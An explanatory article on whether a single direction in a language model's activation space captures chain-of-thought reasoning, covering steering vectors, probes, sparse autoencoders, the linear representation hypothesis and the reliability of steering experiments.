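# Can a single direction in activation space capture chain-of-thought reasoning in language models?

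## Directions in a model's activations, and chain of thought

A large language model can answer a question immediately, or it can first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. On many problems, especially in arithmetic and logic, models get far more answers right when they write out these steps. People usually get a model to do this by asking for the steps in the prompt. Since 2024, researchers have also done it by adding a single vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal state while it runs, even though the prompt still contains a request for an immediate answer.

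In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave grade-school arithmetic problems to LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, with the instruction "Give me the answer directly without explanations." The most likely first tokens were a dollar sign or a number such as 16 or 12, and about three quarters of the answers were wrong. They then kept the same prompt but shifted the model's activations along a single direction, at one layer and only for the first step of the output. The most likely first word became "Let", a common opening for a worked solution, and nearly three quarters of the answers were right.

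The direction's effect may have a simpler explanation than that it holds the model's reasoning, which would be a lot for one direction to hold. The vector might only influence the choice of the first word, after which the model continues in the style that word sets. It might also make answers longer or introduce the format of a worked solution. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of how a model stores information and of what exactly happens when somebody adds or removes a direction.

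These experiments need access to a model's internals, so almost all of them use open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. The models range in size from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It is mostly unknown whether the results hold for the largest commercial systems.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention module moves information between tokens, so the vector for "plays" can include information from "Jordan" earlier in the sentence. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately.

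Both parts add their output to what is already there. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update for a token x at layer l as

h⁽ˡ⁾(x) = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾(x) + a⁽ˡ⁾(x) + m⁽ˡ⁾(x)

where a is the output of attention and m the output of the MLP; the formula leaves out details such as normalization. The running sum h is the residual stream, the vector held for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. The framing comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues' *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), published by the AI company Anthropic. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of the field, compare the stream to a shared memory: because layers add to it and do not overwrite it, different modules can store and retrieve information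 there more or less independently.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token. The model picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. Everything it has written so far is input for what it writes next, so written steps can help because the model can use a subtotal it has already written instead of computing it again.

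An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token during a run. In models of this size, it is typically a list of a few thousand numbers, which makes it a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a unit vector in that space.

### Chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning models

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) made the effect of written steps widely known. In one of its problems, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the prompt included a sample question with only its final answer. When the sample answer also showed its working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered correctly. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), a plain instruction such as "Let's think step by step" also sets off a chain of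 thought, without any sample answers.

In one control that Wei and colleagues ran, the model wrote a row of dots, as long as the equation it needed, before the answer. In another, it wrote the chain of thought after the answer. Neither did noticeably better than ordinary prompting in the two models they tried, Google's LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B. In those models, at least, accuracy didn't improve much with extra length alone or with a prompt that only helped the model access relevant knowledge. A vector that only made answers longer should therefore do little for accuracy.

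Small models now benefit from chain of thought, though they did not in 2022. Wei and colleagues saw gains then only in models of around 100 billion parameters; smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than with direct answers. On the same kind of arithmetic, Qwen3-0.6B, an Alibaba model with 0.6 billion parameters, goes from 7.9 percent correct with direct answers to 59.7 percent with a chain of thought, according to He and colleagues. This has helped researchers, since the internals of such a small model are easy to examine.

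Developers now also train models to write chains of thought. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, often by reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. The pretrained model it started from is its base model. Distillation, which takes less compute, here means fine-tuning a model on reasoning traces written by a stronger model. The Chinese company DeepSeek made several distilled models from the output of its reasoning model R1. In He and colleagues' tests, one of them, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, got 77.4 percent of the arithmetic problems right when it wrote a chain of thought and 36.8 percent when it had to answer directly.

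Those arithmetic problems come from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems with short numerical answers. Four other benchmarks are common in this research. MATH has harder problems from school mathematics competitions. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from the sciences, humanities and social sciences, some of which require calculation and others mainly recall. GPQA has graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, written so that looking things up does not help much. Chain-of-thought prompting does not consistently raise scores on GPQA. Big-Bench Hard is a selection of tasks on which earlier models did badly, many of which involve logical deduction.

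### The linear representation hypothesis

Looking for a "reasoning direction" assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that models represent high-level concepts, such as the language of a text or the sex of the person it describes, as directions in activation space. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) found that people meant at least three things by this hypothesis.

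- Subspace: the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" runs parallel to the difference between "man" and "woman", and so on for all such pairs.
- Measurement: a linear function of the activation gives the probability that the concept is present, for instance that the output will be in French.
- Intervention: adding a suitable vector changes the concept, say from English to French, and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

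Park and colleagues proved that the right inner product (the rule for measuring lengths and angles in the space) unifies the three. They also found such directions for a range of concepts in a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters.

The way a transformer adds things up makes the hypothesis plausible. If an early layer adds a vector that marks the text as French, that vector stays in the sum, and a later layer can pick it out with a weighted sum of the activation's entries. At the very end of the network the effect is exact. Write u₁ and u₂ for the vectors that the model stores for two candidate next tokens, and h for the final activation. The log-odds of the first token against the second are

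log P₁/P₂ = h · (u₁ − u₂)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Replace h by h + αr, and the log-odds change by α r · (u₁ − u₂), whatever h was. A vector pointing towards "Let" and away from "16" would thus multiply the odds of "Let" against "16" by the same factor in every context. Further back there is no such guarantee, because the change has to pass through more attention and more MLPs, which are not linear.

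People do most of their steering in layers before the last. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that the theory of Park and colleagues covers only the last layer, while experiments keep finding the clearest linear structure, and the strongest effects of added vectors, in the middle layers. Nobody has a good explanation for this yet. A study that cites the theory to justify a direction extracted from a middle layer is relying on a result about the last layer.

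The survey also separates a strong form of the hypothesis from a weak one. The strong form, that every feature a model uses is a direction, is false because the days of the week lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak form, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. They show why the choice of feature matters with a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its activations were 62 to 75 percent accurate at identifying whether a stone was black or white, but 99 percent accurate at identifying whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family". "Reasoning" is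 a much vaguer feature than the owner of a stone, so it is especially important for claims about a reasoning direction to be this specific.

The best-known claim about a single direction concerns refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that in each chat model it examined, one direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. The title of Hong and colleagues' paper, a year later, uses the same wording with reasoning and memorization in place of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and found that they differed. The directions for refusals on safety grounds were closer to one another than to those for refusals due to lack of ability. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect on behaviour.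 Different directions can therefore produce similar behaviour, and finding one vector that controls a behaviour does not prove that the model has only one direction for it.

### Finding, adding and removing a direction

The commonest way to find a candidate direction is the difference in means. A researcher runs the model on two sets of inputs, records the activation at the same layer and position each time (often at the last token of the prompt), and subtracts one average from the other:

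r = (mean of h in condition A) − (mean of h in condition B)

Hong and colleagues contrast questions that need reasoning with questions that need recall. Zhang and Viteri (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, instead contrasted step-by-step with immediate answers to the same questions, which gave an early steering vector for chain of thought. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂. Three operations then cover most of what researchers do with it:

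| Operation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | r̂ · h | one number: how far h lies along the direction |
| Addition | h′ = h + αr | h moves along the direction; α sets how far |
| Ablation | h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂ | h loses its component along the direction |

A two-dimensional example shows how these operations work. Suppose the average activation is (3, 1) when the model writes steps and (1, 1) when it does not. Then r = (2, 0) and r̂ = (1, 0). A new activation h = (0.5, 2) has a projection of 0.5 onto r̂. Addition with α = 1 gives (2.5, 2), and ablation gives (0, 2). Neither changes the second coordinate, because r is zero there.

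In the toy example, the average projection is 3 with steps and 1 without. Ablation sets it to 0, a value typical of neither condition, so ablation does not simply undo addition. If a model does worse after ablation, it may have lost something it needed for reasoning, or it may just be in an unfamiliar state. Addition with a large α may also put the model in an unfamiliar state. With α = 1, addition moves the average direct-answer activation from (1, 1) to (3, 1), the average for written steps. He and colleagues settled on α = 10 when they tested a difference-in-means vector for comparison with their own method. In the toy example, that would move the activation to (21, 1).

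A difference in means also includes everything else that differs on average between the two conditions. If the prompts that ask for steps are worded more formally, and formality lies along the second coordinate, the averages might be (3, 2) and (1, 1). Then r = (2, 1), and adding r adds formality along with the steps. A steering vector taken directly from activations like this is dense, and the subtraction doesn't separate the features it combines.

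### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Another way to get a direction is to train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier, on activations with known labels, such as "steps follow" and "no steps follow". The probe computes w · h + b for an activation h and predicts one label if the result is positive and the other if it is negative, so its weight vector w is a candidate direction. Probes take little compute and leave the model unchanged, but they also pick up correlations. For example, Park and colleagues remark that if French texts in the training data were mostly about men, a probe for French could learn to respond to men as well. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

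Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to take the mixture apart. The difficulty they address is superposition: models pack many more features into an activation than it has dimensions, so single neurons respond to several unrelated things. There is room for a great many. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that the number of linearly stored, linearly readable features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active components at a time. In the notation of He and colleagues, it computes

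z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

where z is a long list of feature values, φ is a simple nonlinear function, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping most entries of z at zero. The autoencoders that He and colleagues trained for two Qwen3 models, for instance, let only 192 features be active at once. Each feature has its own column in W_dec, and that column is its direction in activation space. Raising one entry of z and decoding the result gives a vector to add to the residual stream.

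People can often make sense of the features. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, researchers found one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up made the model write about the bridge. But an autoencoder doesn't label its features, and its reconstructions are imperfect. The direction in the arithmetic example at the start is an autoencoder feature, number 8629 of layer 19. The autoencoder's training did not tie that feature to reasoning, so He and colleagues picked it out by comparing prompts with and without a request for steps, then testing the effect of turning it up.

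## What it would mean for one direction to capture reasoning

Turning up feature 8629 makes LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct write out its intermediate steps, and most of its answers are then correct. The claim that the feature's direction captures reasoning could mean any of six things, and each needs its own experiment.

| Claim | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The projection onto the direction separates cases with reasoning from cases without | Classify new examples by their projection alone |
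| Sufficient | Adding the direction starts the behaviour | Add it where the model would otherwise answer directly |
| Necessary | The behaviour, or its benefit, depends on the direction | Ablate it where the model would otherwise write steps |
| Specific | The direction does more than change length, format or wording | Compare it with vectors and prompts that change only those |
| Complete | One vector reproduces the whole behaviour and its accuracy across tasks | Compare it with a chain-of-thought prompt on many tasks, including new ones |
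| Stable | Much the same direction turns up at other layers and token positions, and with other extraction methods and training | Measure the angles between the directions, and use one in place of another |

The usual score for readability is AUROC, the chance that a random case with reasoning has a higher projection onto the direction than a random case without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

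A direction could be necessary for chain-of-thought reasoning in two senses. Ablating it might stop the model from writing steps, or the model might keep writing them but lose the gain in accuracy. The second result would be stronger evidence about reasoning, because it would mean that the steps no longer helped.

Testing whether a direction is stable requires measuring how similar two directions are, and researchers mostly use cosine similarity. This is the dot product of the two unit vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance. But it is still weak agreement, because only 9 percent of one vector's squared length lies along the other. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri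 et al., 2026) tests whether a direction persists through a chain of thought by extracting it separately at several token positions and averaging the cosine over all pairs.

A direction can pass some of these tests and fail others. For instance, each of the 11 refusal directions was roughly sufficient, but the direction was not stable across sets of refusals.

### Format, mode, behaviour or correct inference

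The word "reasoning" is also ambiguous. Sometimes it means the format of a worked solution, with an opening such as "Let's", a series of steps and a final answer line. A model can produce all this and still reason badly, as Wei and colleagues found with smaller models in 2022.

Reasoning can also mean a mode that the model enters at the start of its output. Once the model has written a few steps, more steps are the most likely continuation, so it continues without further intervention. He et al. intervened only on the first step of the output, so their result is about this kind of mode.

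Other researchers look for directions for single behaviours, such as backtracking, in which a model gives up one approach and returns to an earlier point. A vector that makes a model backtrack more could help when the model has gone wrong but do harm when its approach was right.

The most ambitious claim is that a direction captures correct inference, so that moving activations along it makes the reasoning steps more likely to be valid. Nwadike and colleagues point out that controlling a behaviour such as backtracking improves answers only indirectly, which leaves open whether a model has a usable direction for correctness. They add that correctness is harder to study than a trait of a finished answer because it can change several times within one chain, as the model takes a wrong turn, backtracks and recovers. This means there are many token positions at which to look for a direction or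 add one. In the very small model they trained on arithmetic puzzles, they could read correctness from the activations but could not reliably improve the answers by steering.

### Small examples in which the claims come apart

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the model is about to write steps and 0 when it is not, and the second is a copy of the first. Later layers compute the log-odds of opening with "Let" rather than with a number as

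s = 4h₁ − 2

and never use h₂. The direction (0, 1) is then perfectly readable, with an AUROC of 1.0, because h₂ always matches h₁. It is also causally idle. Adding any multiple of it leaves s unchanged, and so does ablating it.

Linear probes often find such unused features in real models too, according to *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text as input.

The difference in means in this example is r = (1, 1). Adding r to a direct-answer activation (0, 0) raises s from −2 to 2. Ablating r from (1, 1) gives (0, 0), which lowers s back to −2. By these tests r is sufficient and necessary, even though half of its squared length lies along the idle coordinate.

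A direction can also be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose instead that the model writes steps if either coordinate is above 0.5, where h₁ responds to a request for steps and h₂ to a hard problem. Adding (1, 0) always makes the model write steps. But if the user asks for steps on a hard problem, the activation is (1, 1), and ablating (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), so the model still writes them.

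Specificity fails most easily when a difference in means mixes two things. Let h₁ now stand for the format of a worked solution and h₂ for careful inference. Prompts that ask for steps raise both, so r is again (1, 1). If adding (1, 0) gives the same accuracy as adding (1, 1), and adding (0, 1) gives no improvement, then r works through format alone. The improvement would still be real, because a model that writes out its working can use its own subtotals, but it would be wrong to call r a direction for inference. Researchers don't have these two coordinates separately, so they have to build the comparison, for instance with a vector taken from badly reasoned solutions in the same format.

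### Can a fixed vector do any reasoning?

A steering vector is the same for every question. To solve the cafeteria problem, a model must compute 23 − 20 = 3, but the vector contains neither 23 nor 20, because the researcher computed it before the model received the problem. If h(x₁) and h(x₂) are the activations for two questions, adding the vector r with strength α changes them to h(x₁) + αr and h(x₂) + αr. The difference between them is still h(x₁) − h(x₂), so the vector adds nothing that distinguishes the questions. It seems to follow that a fixed vector can only select computations the model already has.

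The argument applies equally to a fixed prompt, where there is some evidence for it. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) trained small networks to predict flips of coins with random biases, then searched for the best soft prompt, a fixed series of trained vectors placed before the input. A soft prompt could make the networks optimal predictors for one particular coin, but not for a mixture of two coins. Some methods that changed the networks' weights could do so for the mixture. In this experiment, then, the fixed input could select a task from the training data but not add a new one. Coin flips are very different from word problems, though, and a soft prompt enters the network at a different place from a steering vector.

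A vector with no information about a particular question may still hold information that helps with many questions. If every answer in a benchmark is a whole number, a vector that favours whole numbers could raise accuracy a little without any reasoning. This matters most for vectors trained on a benchmark, since training can find such regularities.

The main reply to the argument is that later layers are nonlinear, so the same vector can have different effects on different questions. Suppose h₂ holds a number between 0 and 1 that the model has taken from the question, and a later layer computes

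g = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1)

With h₁ = 0, g is zero for every question. Adding the fixed vector (1, 0) makes g equal to h₂, which depends on the question, so the output is 0.3 for one question and 0.8 for another.

For small pushes there is a general formula. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the change in the model's output scores as approximately

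αJ(x)r

where J(x), the Jacobian, lists how strongly each output score responds to each entry of the activation. The vector r is fixed, but J(x) depends on the prompt x. At the very end of the network, after any normalization, it is the same for every prompt, which is why the log-odds formula for the last layer held whatever h was.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations in Llama-3.1-8B around the circle of weekdays in equal steps and measured how unevenly the output changed. At layer 2, the output hardly changed near each weekday but changed quickly in between. At layer 28, near the end of the model, the change was smoother. The direction of the effect might vary as well as its size. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) describes how one steering vector could strengthen a feature in one activation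 and push the opposite way in another. If so, an interpretation of the vector would hold only for activations like those it came from.

The reply is correct about effects, but it does not show that the vector contains any information about the question. In the gate example, the numbers 0.3 and 0.8 came from h₂, the rule for using them came from the network's weights, and the vector only made the selection. The reply does show that a fixed vector need not do the same thing to every question. *IDEEA* (2026) treats the fixed direction as a central limitation of ordinary steering for practical reasons, and proposes choosing the direction to suit the input.

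The phrase "computations that the model already has" is also ambiguous. A vector might return the model to a state it normally enters when it reasons. It might instead change the activations so much that later layers favour the desired output through a computation the model never normally performs. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports experiments that distinguish these cases.

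Shih and colleagues began with a task where they knew what the model should compute next. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Then they edited the part of an activation that held one hidden bit of the state, leaving the written text unchanged. A model that computes from this activation should apply the next move to the edited bit. A Qwen model did so in 80 percent of cases in one version of the task and 91 percent in another. When they edited the same number of random dimensions instead, the rate was about 2 percent. When they kept the original edit but changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had not simply inserted an answer.

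The vector added in this edit depended on the current state. It was the average activation for the state with the bit flipped, minus the average activation for the current state. Changing the bit from 0 to 1 therefore takes the opposite vector from changing it from 1 to 0. Adding the same vector every time could set the bit to a chosen value, but could not flip both 0 to 1 and 1 to 0.

For comparison, Shih and colleagues tested Function Vectors, fixed vectors made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. One vector made a Llama model translate from English to Spanish, and another made a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense. If such a vector recreates the model's normal state for the task, copying in the real activation from a correct demonstration should work too. But copying it in at a single layer had less than 2 percent of the effect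 of copying activations in at that layer and every later one. The successful steering vectors were 26 times as long as the typical natural difference in Llama and 77 times as long in Qwen, and they had very little effect when scaled down to natural size.

Shih and colleagues looked at only two settings, chosen because steering worked well there, but their results show that a fixed vector can change an answer without recreating the normal state at the layer where it is added. A vector might therefore make a model start writing chain-of-thought steps through a different internal process than a prompt does. Reporting the vector's length relative to the natural difference between the two conditions would help.

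### How steering experiments can mislead

Adding any large vector to a model's activations can disturb the model. If a random vector of the same length also stops Llama from giving an immediate answer, then the success of a "reasoning vector" is little evidence that its direction matters. Random vectors are the least demanding comparison, because most random directions have little to do with anything the model computes. Vectors from other contrasts, such as formal versus informal text, are a better comparison. Shih and colleagues found that Llama responded selectively to the task's own steering vector, while Qwen responded to several structured vectors of the same length.

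Researchers also need to report the model's score without steering, on the same questions and with the same prompt, so that readers can tell whether steering improved it. A second baseline, in which the prompt simply asks for steps, shows how much of the available improvement the vector delivers. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) included both baselines when comparing steering methods on several kinds of task. Steering improved some scores over the unsteered models, but in all three models prompting beat every reported steering method at following instructions and at completing a task after a follow-up turn. On reasoning problems, improvements on the benchmark used to set up the steering did not consistently carry over to other problems. A vector with that pattern may be sufficient on one benchmark without being complete.

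Searching for the best settings inflates results. Suppose a researcher tries 32 layers, five strengths and three token positions, or 480 combinations, on 100 questions that the model gets right a quarter of the time. If each combination only reshuffles which questions the model gets right, the best one will still score about 38 percent by chance. Testing that combination on new questions removes this error. Random vectors should go through the same search, or the comparison will favour the vector that was tested with 480 combinations.

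A steering vector's average effect can hide opposite effects on different examples. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested difference-in-means vectors in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 multiple-choice datasets, mostly about a model's personality and attitudes. For each question, they took the score of the answer that showed the trait minus the score of the other answer, and measured the slope of this difference as they increased the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5. On several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions, meaning that steering towards the trait made the model less likely to choose the answer that showed it.

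Part of the variation came from features of the questions that had nothing to do with the trait. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was labelled A, and others when it was labelled B or when it was "Yes". This happened even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they extracted the vectors. Some traits hardly responded to steering. On average, the vectors also worked less well when the prompt contained an added instruction to show or avoid the trait.

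In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found similar results on 36 of these datasets with the Llama model. Steering raised the average across the datasets, but it moved about a third of individual examples in the wrong direction. That share ranged from 3 to 50 percent depending on the dataset.

Both groups measured a choice between two short answers, so their percentages may not carry over to long chains of thought. But researchers can still count how many wrong answers steering corrects and how many right answers it spoils. If steering raises accuracy from 25 to 75 percent, it may have corrected 50 answers in every 100 and spoiled none, or corrected 65 and spoiled 15. Reporting both numbers would show whether the vector is reliable or only helpful on balance.

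### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a reliable effect does not identify a unique direction. Braun and colleagues extracted vectors for the same traits with seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included an answer, an instruction or examples. Vectors from the same samples but different prompts had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so some pairs were almost at right angles. No prompt type clearly did better than the others, and their success rose and fell together across datasets.

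Venkatesh and Kurapath offer a mathematical explanation. If J(x)v₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then

J(x)(r + v₀) = J(x)r

and, to a first approximation, r and r + v₀ have the same effect on the output. There are infinitely many such vectors whenever the model ignores at least one direction at that layer. In the first toy example the model ignored h₂, so adding (1, 1), (1, 0) or (1, −5) always raises s by 4.

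The proof covers only small pushes, for which the linear approximation holds, and only one prompt at a time. J(x) changes with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one question may affect another. To have no effect on any prompt, v₀ would have to lie in the ignored directions of every prompt, and there may be far fewer such directions.

Their experiments are harder to interpret. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct towards traits such as formality and politeness, and scored the output with separate classifiers. Adding a random vector of length 1 at right angles to the steering vector made almost no difference to the scores. This is unsurprising if the steering vector was much longer than 1, as it may have been. They also compared the difference in means with a vector from another method, the direction in which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama,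 the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, so they pointed in partly opposite directions, but they gave similar scores. Either very different vectors can produce the same change of sentiment, or neither vector changed it much. To tell which, we would need to compare the steered outputs with those of the unsteered model.

Braun and colleagues provide better evidence that different vectors can have the same effect when added, because they compared steered outputs with unsteered ones. But such vectors may have very different effects when ablated. In the toy example, adding (1, 1) and adding (1, −5) have identical effects. Ablating (1, 1) from the activation (1, 1) lowers s from 2 to −2, while ablating (1, −5) from it gives about (1.15, 0.23) and raises s to 2.6.

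### Predicting where steering will work

Some of this unreliability can be predicted from the activations. Braun and colleagues looked at the difference in activations for each pair of examples, which are averaged to give the steering vector. When these differences pointed in similar directions, the average vector steered better and moved fewer examples the wrong way. Steering also worked better when the two sets of activations overlapped less along the vector. Braun (2026) concludes in his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that adding a constant vector is often too simple, because many behaviours do not correspond to one straight line in activation space.

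Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested several such predictors on 38 datasets and six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖r‖² / (V₊ + V₋)

Here ‖r‖² is the squared length of the difference in means, and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of the activations in each condition. If r has length 2 and each condition has a variance of 1, the ratio is 4/2 = 2. If each condition has a variance of 8, the ratio is 0.25, and individual examples vary so much that the average difference describes few of them. Across datasets and layers, the correlation between this ratio and the strength of steering was 0.76.

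In artificial activations built from known features, where the true direction was known, the ratio was high when the difference in means pointed close to that direction (rank correlation 0.91). This suggests that steering often fails because the difference in means points in the wrong direction. The evidence from real models is a correlation, though, and it comes from multiple-choice questions. A high ratio could also come from a clean difference in something irrelevant. If every request for steps has the same formal wording, the two conditions will separate very well partly because of that wording, and the ratio can't be used to detect this.

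*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used a different predictor, the logit lens. It converts an activation from an earlier layer directly into scores for the next token, skipping the remaining layers. Billa recorded how often the correct token scored highest. Across 24 sets of simple questions, the best accuracy at any layer predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

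He also trained small nonlinear networks to recover the answer from the same activations, and distinguished three cases. If neither the network nor the logit lens recovers the answer, the information isn't there yet, so steering can't use it. If only the network does, the information is present, but steering with a difference in means will probably fail. If both do, steering usually works. Sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" are an example of the second case in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google. The nonlinear network was 91 percent accurate at layer 5, but the logit lens didn't recover the answer before layer 18, and steering at the middle layer had no effect.

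Billa's measure depends on a correct next token, so it fits some claims about reasoning much better than others. It could help predict where a vector will make "Let" the first word of an answer, but it may not help predict whether a calculation two hundred tokens later will be right. His results also complicate the rule of thumb that middle layers are best for steering. A difference-in-means vector for refusal worked at the middle layer of a small Llama model, whereas factual answers in Gemma responded to steering only at late layers. A failed attempt to steer reasoning at one layer is therefore weak evidence that no direction exists at other layers.

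### Features with more than one dimension

Some features may need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multidimensional feature as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together, and as irreducible otherwise. A feature for location might split into latitude and longitude, if the two are independent. A feature for dog breeds might split into parts that are never active together, since a dog is normally of one breed at a time. In real activations these conditions hold only approximately, so the paper measures degrees of reducibility.

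Their main example is the circle of weekdays. They gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", replaced the starting day's position on the circle with that of another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama answered 29. GPT-2 also has a circle but got only 8 right, so having the circle does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

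Projecting points on a circle onto a single direction can give different points the same value or crowd them together. Suppose the days of the week are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday is then at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), so their projections onto (1, 0) are identical. Other directions separate Tuesday from Sunday but give other days identical or close projections.

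Steering with a single vector fails too. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43), gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest to Thursday, so the vector that moves Monday forward a day moves Friday back a day. Moving every weekday forward takes a rotation, which adds a different vector to each day. This could explain effects that reverse between examples, like those Tan and colleagues found, although their data don't show that it does.

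It is less certain that the circle represents anything between the seven days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that these shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to the time of day, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train, whereas moving it off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. If they are right, a smooth curve drawn through a few average activations can pass through regions the model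 never uses.

Chain of thought could need more than one dimension in either sense. If backtracking, checking and doing arithmetic each have their own direction and vary independently, reasoning is reducible, and a claim about one direction should name the behaviour it concerns. If the right way to move an activation depends on where it already is, as with the weekdays, adding a single vector will help on some questions and hurt on others. A researcher can look for remaining dimensions by ablating the first direction and computing a new difference in means from the ablated activations. If the new vector still starts a chain of thought, the first direction was enough to start one but was not the only direction that could.

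## Telling reasoning questions from recall questions along one direction

The best-known claim about a single reasoning direction concerns a model's activations at the end of a question, before it has written anything. Hong and colleagues found that these activations differ along one direction depending on whether the question calls for a calculation, such as "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?", or a fact, such as "What is the capital city of the USA?" They argue that this direction switches the model between working an answer out and recalling it. They define memorization as solving a familiar problem but failing on a systematically altered version.

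The evidence that the direction is readable is strong, but it is less clear what the projection measures and whether it has much to do with chain of thought.

### Sorting the questions

Hong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to score each MMLU-Pro question from 0 for pure recall to 1 for multi-step reasoning. The reasoning set contained the questions that scored above 0.5, the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, and MGSM, a set of similar problems translated into ten other languages. The recall set contained the remaining MMLU-Pro questions, the short factual questions of PopQA, and the humanities part of C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions.

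They ran these questions through the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B, Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and OLMo2-7B, and took the difference in means at the last token of the question. This gives a separate vector for each layer, so the "single direction" of the title is one direction per layer.

In plots of a middle layer, a straight line separated reasoning questions from recall questions in all four base models, and the language and format of the questions made little difference. In all eight models, reasoning questions mostly had a positive cosine with the vector and recall questions a negative one, especially in the middle layers. Programming problems fell near the boundary, which fits the common view that they need both knowledge and reasoning. In three of the four families, the base and instruction-tuned models had very similar cosines layer by layer, so Hong and colleagues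 suggest that the direction forms during pretraining.

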